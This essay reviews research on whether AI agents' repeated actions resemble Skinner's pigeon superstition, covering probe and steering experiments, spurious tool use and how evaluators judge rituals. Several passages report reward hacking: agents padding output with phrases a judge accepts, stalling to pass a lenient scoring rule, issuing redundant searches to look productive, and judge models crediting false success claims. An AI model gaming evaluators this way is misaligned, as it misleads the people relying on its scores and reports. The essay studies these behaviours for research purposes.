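An agent that keeps repeating an action may seem to expect it to work this time. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested the related question of whether an agent's internal activity also ranks a bad action highest when the agent chooses it.

The study covered three models in two settings. In the first, an agent had 24 steps to cross a five-by-five grid with obstacles, and it could see only the squares next to it. The second was WebShop, the simulated shop used to test AgentPRM, with a limit of 15 steps. An attempt counted as containing a loop if the agent did one action, then another, then the same two again.

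Luo and colleagues trained a simple linear formula, called a probe, to predict the value of each available action from the model's internal activity. On the grid, the value depended on the length of the shortest remaining route, given what the agent had seen so far. In the shop, it was the average reward over 40 continuations after the agent clicked on a product. They then compared the probe's top-ranked action with the one the model preferred.

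| Model | Grid: attempts with a loop | Grid: probe right, choice wrong | Shop: attempts with a loop | Shop: probe right, choice wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.2% | 58.3% | 8.9% | 43.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32.5% | 37.5% | 36.3% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 41.6% | 34.2% | 29.4% | 39.8% |

The second and fourth columns of figures are shares of all decisions tested. When the model chose wrongly, the probe identified the better action in more than 95% of cases on the grid and 79% to 89% in the shop. The models' internal activity therefore usually contained enough information to make a better choice.

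This result counts against reading every loop as a mistaken belief in progress. If an agent returned to the same square because it overestimated the value of going there, a probe of its internal activity should rank that move too highly. But the probe usually ranked a different move first, and the model did not act on that ranking. An observer could not tell these two faults apart from the trace alone. However, the figures cover decisions in general, not only those inside loops, so some loops may still come from mistaken estimates.

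Information that a probe can extract from a model also isn't necessarily a judgement that the model uses. To investigate this, Luo and colleagues first pushed the models' internal activity in the direction that the probe associated with a higher value, but this had little consistent effect on the models' choices.

Their second method used natural differences in the models' activity. For example, they gave a model two versions of the same grid, one with a square blocked and one with it free, and recorded the changes in its activity and in the values of the possible moves. From many such pairs, they learned what change in activity normally accompanies a given difference in value. They then added the corresponding change while the agent was working, to favour the action that the probe ranked highest.

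| Setting and model | Result before | Result after | Loops before | Loops after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 14% success | 30% success | 85.0% | 64.0% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 58% success | 64% success | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 59% success | 68% success | 41.0% | 32.0% |
| Shop, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.473 reward | 0.501 reward | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Shop, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.417 reward | 0.458 reward | 15.5% | 14.9% |
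| Shop, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.358 reward | 0.452 reward | 2.0% | 1.8% |

The results improved in all six cases. The grid tests used only 100 maps, so the two smaller gains there could be due to chance. Luo and colleagues also replaced impossible moves on the grid with the best valid move according to the probe, which may account for some of the improvement.

In the shop, rewards rose although loops became only slightly less common, so most of the gain must have come from other decisions. Qwen2.5-32B gained the most, and it rarely looped in the attempts chosen for this test. Steering changed 55.1% of its tested decisions.

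These improvements show that the information in the models' activity can guide better decisions. They don't establish that the models were already using it as an estimate of success, because the added change steered them toward a particular action. An agent with a correct internal estimate could still learn a ritual, since a process reward model could reward a loop that the estimate rates poorly. But Luo and colleagues did not train the models on either task, so the loops they observed could not have come from rewards given during the study.

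## Where the comparison with superstition holds and where it fails

Skinner called his pigeons' behaviour "a sort of superstition", and AI researchers have since used the word for habits that agents learn in training. Applied to a trained agent, the comparison makes an argument in four steps:

1. Reward arrives whether or not the agent performs the pattern.
2. The pattern becomes more common because reward happens to follow it.
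3. The agent keeps performing the pattern although it is useless.
4. The agent has therefore mistaken a coincidence for a cause.

| Step | Inert habit | Random-reward training | Ritual that fools an evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward ignores the pattern | Yes, now | Yes | No |
| Reward happened to follow it | Sometimes | Not enough to explain its growth | No, the pattern earns the reward |
| It persists though useless | Yes | Not shown | Useless for the task, but not for the score |
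| The learner made a mistake about causes | Not shown | Not shown | Usually not |

### When reward ignores the pattern

Random rewards satisfy the first step because Chen and colleagues define them as independent of both the problem and the response. With an inert habit, reward does not depend on the pattern now, but it may have in the past. The agent that kept writing a reminder about leap years had once needed it. Its habit was outdated rather than superstitious, like that of a person who still checks a door that now locks itself.

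A useless habit can also mislead someone who plays no part in the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes search agents trained without any reward for efficiency. They issued many nearly identical queries, which did not improve their accuracy but made them look productive on a dashboard that counted searches.

### A feeder that responds to turning

The comparison with superstition fails for rituals that fool an evaluator, because the reward does depend on the behavior. In the training run that collapsed into "Thought Process:", the judge usually accepted the phrase, so the policy was rewarded for writing it. The animal counterpart would be a pigeon whose feeder has a faulty sensor and releases food whenever the bird turns in a circle. The pigeon would correctly learn that turning produces food, and if the experimenter meant to reward something else, the error would be in the feeder.

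*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) reports an almost literal case of a ritual. An agent in a simple grid world learned to delay its answer by turning on the spot, which gave it no new evidence. The scoring rule accepted any action that a teacher program rated within a factor of 20 of the best one. A step without evidence lowered the rating by a factor of only about 1.2, so it passed. The developers then capped such steps. They also stopped the teacher from taking the agent's error rate into account, because frequent wrong answers had made further delay look worthwhile.

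An agent may be unable to discover this kind of fault. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves that, without further assumptions, no agent can avoid the problem, because it does not know how the reward it observes relates to the true reward. An agent can do better if its data allow it to check rewards against each other.

The case is less clear when a critic supplies the credit. Suppose comments don't affect the final tests or the reward, but the critic gives a higher estimate of success after them because the two happened to coincide. If we count the critic as part of the learner, all four steps hold until the final results correct its estimate. This would be the closest match to Skinner's account, but the experiments on value and step scores do not trace a lasting habit to this kind of error.

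### Learning from a planted coincidence

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained an agent on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually call for Python. They added an irrelevant tag that looked like a web-index number to every factual question. When they then added the tag to school mathematics problems, the agent searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% of the same problems without the tag.

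This resembles Morse and Skinner's pigeons, which pecked differently when the key changed to an irrelevant colour. But the colour was never connected with food, whereas the tag predicted throughout training that a search would help. The agent had learned a rule that worked until the researchers moved the tag. Training could not correct the rule because no mathematics problem in training carried the tag.

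The agent learned only some of the coincidences available to it. When the researchers instead put tags suggesting Python on the mathematics problems, the agent used Python only slightly more often on tagged factual questions. It had improved at the factual questions during training but not at the mathematics. Tags suggesting code on the factual questions also had little effect, raising unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 percentage points. The habit seems to have required both a tool that the agent had learned to use well and a tag whose meaning suited that tool. Penalizing each tool call that a judge model considered unnecessary almost eliminated the habit.

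### Which account of the pigeons fits random rewards

Staddon and Simmelhag argued that reward only eliminates behaviour that is less closely linked to it, so when food arrives regardless of what the animal does, the behaviour that remains reflects the animal rather than the reward. They are easily read as making the weaker claim that reward strengthens what an animal was already inclined to do. Their list of the sources of behaviour begins with past experience in similar situations.

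For a language model, that experience is mostly its earlier training, and here their account fits better than Skinner's. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python in most of its solutions before training with random rewards made it do so in nearly all of them. Mao and colleagues also found that a model's response to rewards depends on how much earlier training it has had. The earliest versions of OLMo2 barely improved even with correct rewards. Later versions improved with correct rewards but little with random ones, and even later ones sometimes improved greatly with both. These differences can't be fully judged from a model's current score. Two versions each solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems, but after training with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%.

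Neither account explains why the code habit grew. Skinner's account requires an accidental reward to strengthen a response more than missed rewards weaken it, but in the basic policy-gradient method these effects cancel out on average. Staddon and Simmelhag's comparison with breeding white mice doesn't explain growth because the mice were all white from the start. A closer comparison would be a breeding procedure that favours whichever colour is already common. If the leading explanation is right, clipping would similarly favour behaviour that is already common, and it has no obvious counterpart in a pigeon.

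Staddon and Simmelhag also doubted that an animal would keep confusing coincidences with effects of its own behaviour. We make a similar distinction when we turn our heads and the room does not seem to spin. Staddon and Simmelhag allowed that an animal with only a few observations might be superstitious for a while. Training an agent on small batches carries the same risk. *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020) describes a team game in which every player receives the rewards its teammates earn as well as its own. The developers used larger batches to prevent what they called superstition.

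### Persistence after the reward stops

Skinner's hopping pigeon continued long after the food stopped, but the habit eventually faded. Group-based training has no such process, because if every attempt earns zero, no attempt has an advantage and the habit stays as common as it was. A critic would at first predict a reward, so every attempt would fall short of the prediction. But this would happen with or without the habit, so on average the habit would still become neither more nor less common. In a deployed model whose parameters no longer change, a lack of reward has no effect. We can therefore learn less from a habit's persistence in an AI agent than in a pigeon.

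A habit can persist after it stops working, even when a better action is available and rewarded. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models on puzzle games in which a key usually opens a chest, but occasionally the lock has changed and only a hammer works. In the version where locks rarely change, a player should switch to the hammer after the key has failed twice.

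When the example games showed this switch in no more than 1 of 232 such decisions, none of 90 reinforcement-learning runs learned it. The runs also reduced the models' small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch, so persisting with the key did not mean that the models were unable to learn.

A run can learn to switch to the hammer only from a group of attempts in which at least one tries the hammer and succeeds. The number of such groups expected before training was a good predictor of whether a run would learn to switch. The chance was one in ten with about 10 expected groups, even with 35, and nine in ten with 80. By the same reasoning, a bug-fixing agent that always ends with a summary won't learn to leave it out, even if doing so would earn more reward, because it never tries.

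### Differences between learners

Skinner's account predicts that accidents will give different learners different habits, while Staddon and Simmelhag expected similar learners to end up behaving alike. The puzzle experiments partly support Skinner. Of 210 runs in which the switch was fairly rare, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine rules tested, 53 learned to for all nine, and the other 19 learned to for some. Runs with the same settings could end at opposite extremes.

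However, the behaviour did not originate by chance, because the models had already learned both actions from the example games and the reward for switching was real. Chance mainly determined whether a run saw enough early successes. Random rewards also produced very different accuracy in runs that started from the same model, but accuracy does not show whether the runs developed different habits. Skinner's account predicts that habits will differ between copies of the same model, while Staddon and Simmelhag's predicts that they will differ mainly between models. To test these predictions, researchers would have to train many copies of several models with random rewards and record which phrases became more common in each copy.

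### Habits that keep time

The third step of the argument assumes that the habit is useless, but it may help the learner keep time. The agent in the Invest game may have used its walk to the corner this way. *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2019) provides stronger evidence from a task designed to measure timing. Agents with an internal memory counted time inside their networks, while agents without one also solved the task by using their own movements to keep time, much as animals seem to do.

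A language-model agent can usually reread its trace, so it has less need for this kind of clock. But actions that look idle may help it in other ways, for example when filler text gives it more computation before it answers.

### How people judge rituals

If the error usually lies in the evaluator, research on how people judge rituals may be more relevant than research on how pigeons acquire them. In *Evaluating ritual efficacy*, Legare and Souza (2012) studied simpatias, Brazilian rituals for problems such as asthma, unemployment and infidelity. They analysed 50 published simpatias, identified nine common features, and wrote pairs of new simpatias that differed in one feature. In one pair, a person goes to a crossroads and says "Problem, stay here!" on either one day or five.

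In the first rating study, 80 Brazilian adults judged how well rituals would work, and each person saw only one version from each pair. A second study covered 22 Brazilians who believed in simpatias, and a third covered 68 American students who were unfamiliar with the practice. The table shows how many points each feature added to a ritual's perceived effectiveness on a ten-point scale.

| Feature | Brazilian adults | Brazilian believers | American students |
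|---|---|---|---|
| More repetition | 1.58 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| More steps | 1.88 | 1.48 | 0.59 |
| A specific time | 1.15 | 1.20 | Not significant |
| A religious icon | Not significant | 1.65 | 0.56 |
| A specific place or material | Not significant | Not tested | Not tested |

Repetition and extra steps raised the ratings in all three groups. The evidence on specificity is weaker, because a specific time mattered only to the Brazilians, and a specific place or material made no significant difference. The American results are fragile because the three significant differences only just passed the usual threshold, and the analysis treated three ratings from each student as if they came from different people. The students were also much more sceptical. On a scale from 1 (most effective) to 10 (least effective), their average rating was 8.18, compared with 4.45 for the Brazilian believers.

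The experimental design closely matches the evaluator's situation. A person reads about a procedure, cannot check its effect, and scores it, while the experimenter changes one feature. In UT Austin's *Repetitious, Time-Intensive Magical Rituals Considered More Effective, Study Shows* (2012), Legare suggests that a mechanic who reports inspecting something five times will lead the customer to overestimate the work. An agent that reports running the same test five times might have the same effect on an evaluator. However, the mechanic is an illustration, and the experiments did not include ordinary technical work.

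The comparison fails in two ways. Repeating an inspection can reveal something the first one missed, so giving credit for it is not necessarily a mistake. Judge models may also respond to different features than people do. In *Gaming the Judge*, they gave much more undeserved credit for false claims of success than for careful-sounding deliberation. People's ratings of simpatias therefore suggest which features to test in agent traces, but they cannot predict which ones will fool a particular judge.

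The ratings also leave out the training that turns an evaluator's mistake into a habit. The closest equivalent would be people passing on the rituals that seem most effective. The 50 published simpatias give this idea mixed support. As the idea would predict, simpatias with many steps were much more common than those with few, but only 11 specified a time and 23 did not. Legare and Souza did not study how the rituals spread.

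### Whether the words imply beliefs

Words such as "superstition" and "sense of progress" suggest that an agent believes something, but a trained policy may have no beliefs. Skinner wrote only that the bird "behaves as if" its actions produced the food, yet Bontrager and colleagues attribute to him the hypothesis that the pigeons assumed their actions had a causal influence.

One reply is to define the terms by behaviour alone. The definition of a ritual already does this, since it mentions only a pattern's frequency and effects. False progress requires an estimate of progress, which can be a number from a value model or a verdict from a judge, and "sense of progress" is then shorthand for that estimate. The developers of the Roller Champions agents likewise used "superstition" for a problem with noisy rewards, without claiming anything about the agents' beliefs.

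This reply works for rituals and false progress, but it cannot support the conclusion that the agent has mistaken a coincidence for a cause. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) formally describes what such a mistake could involve. An agent assigns probabilities to several possible causal models, then uses them to choose its actions. In one example, a people called the Aitions pray every morning and take the sunrise as proof that their model is correct. They could discover a mistake by skipping a prayer. A policy that performs a useless pattern in every attempt also provides no evidence of what happens without it, but the policy need not contain any causal model.

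The puzzle experiments show why inferring beliefs from choices is risky. After a reliable key fails once, the correct probability that the lock has changed is 21%, and after it fails twice, 57%. Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer 22% and 56% of the time in those cases, so their choices seemed to reflect accurate beliefs. After reinforcement learning, they chose it 10% and 77% of the time, although the evidence in the game was the same. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues explain that the training rewarded good choices, not accurate probabilities, and that the choices had improved.

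More demanding tests of behaviour could provide better evidence of belief. Researchers could ask an agent to predict its chance of success with and without its usual summary, then offer it a small reward for leaving the summary out. If it predicted failure without the summary and refused the reward, it would behave much more like a superstitious person than an agent that merely writes summaries does. The researchers would have to ask about success at the task rather than the score, because an agent that expects a lower score without a summary is correct if the judge rewards summaries.
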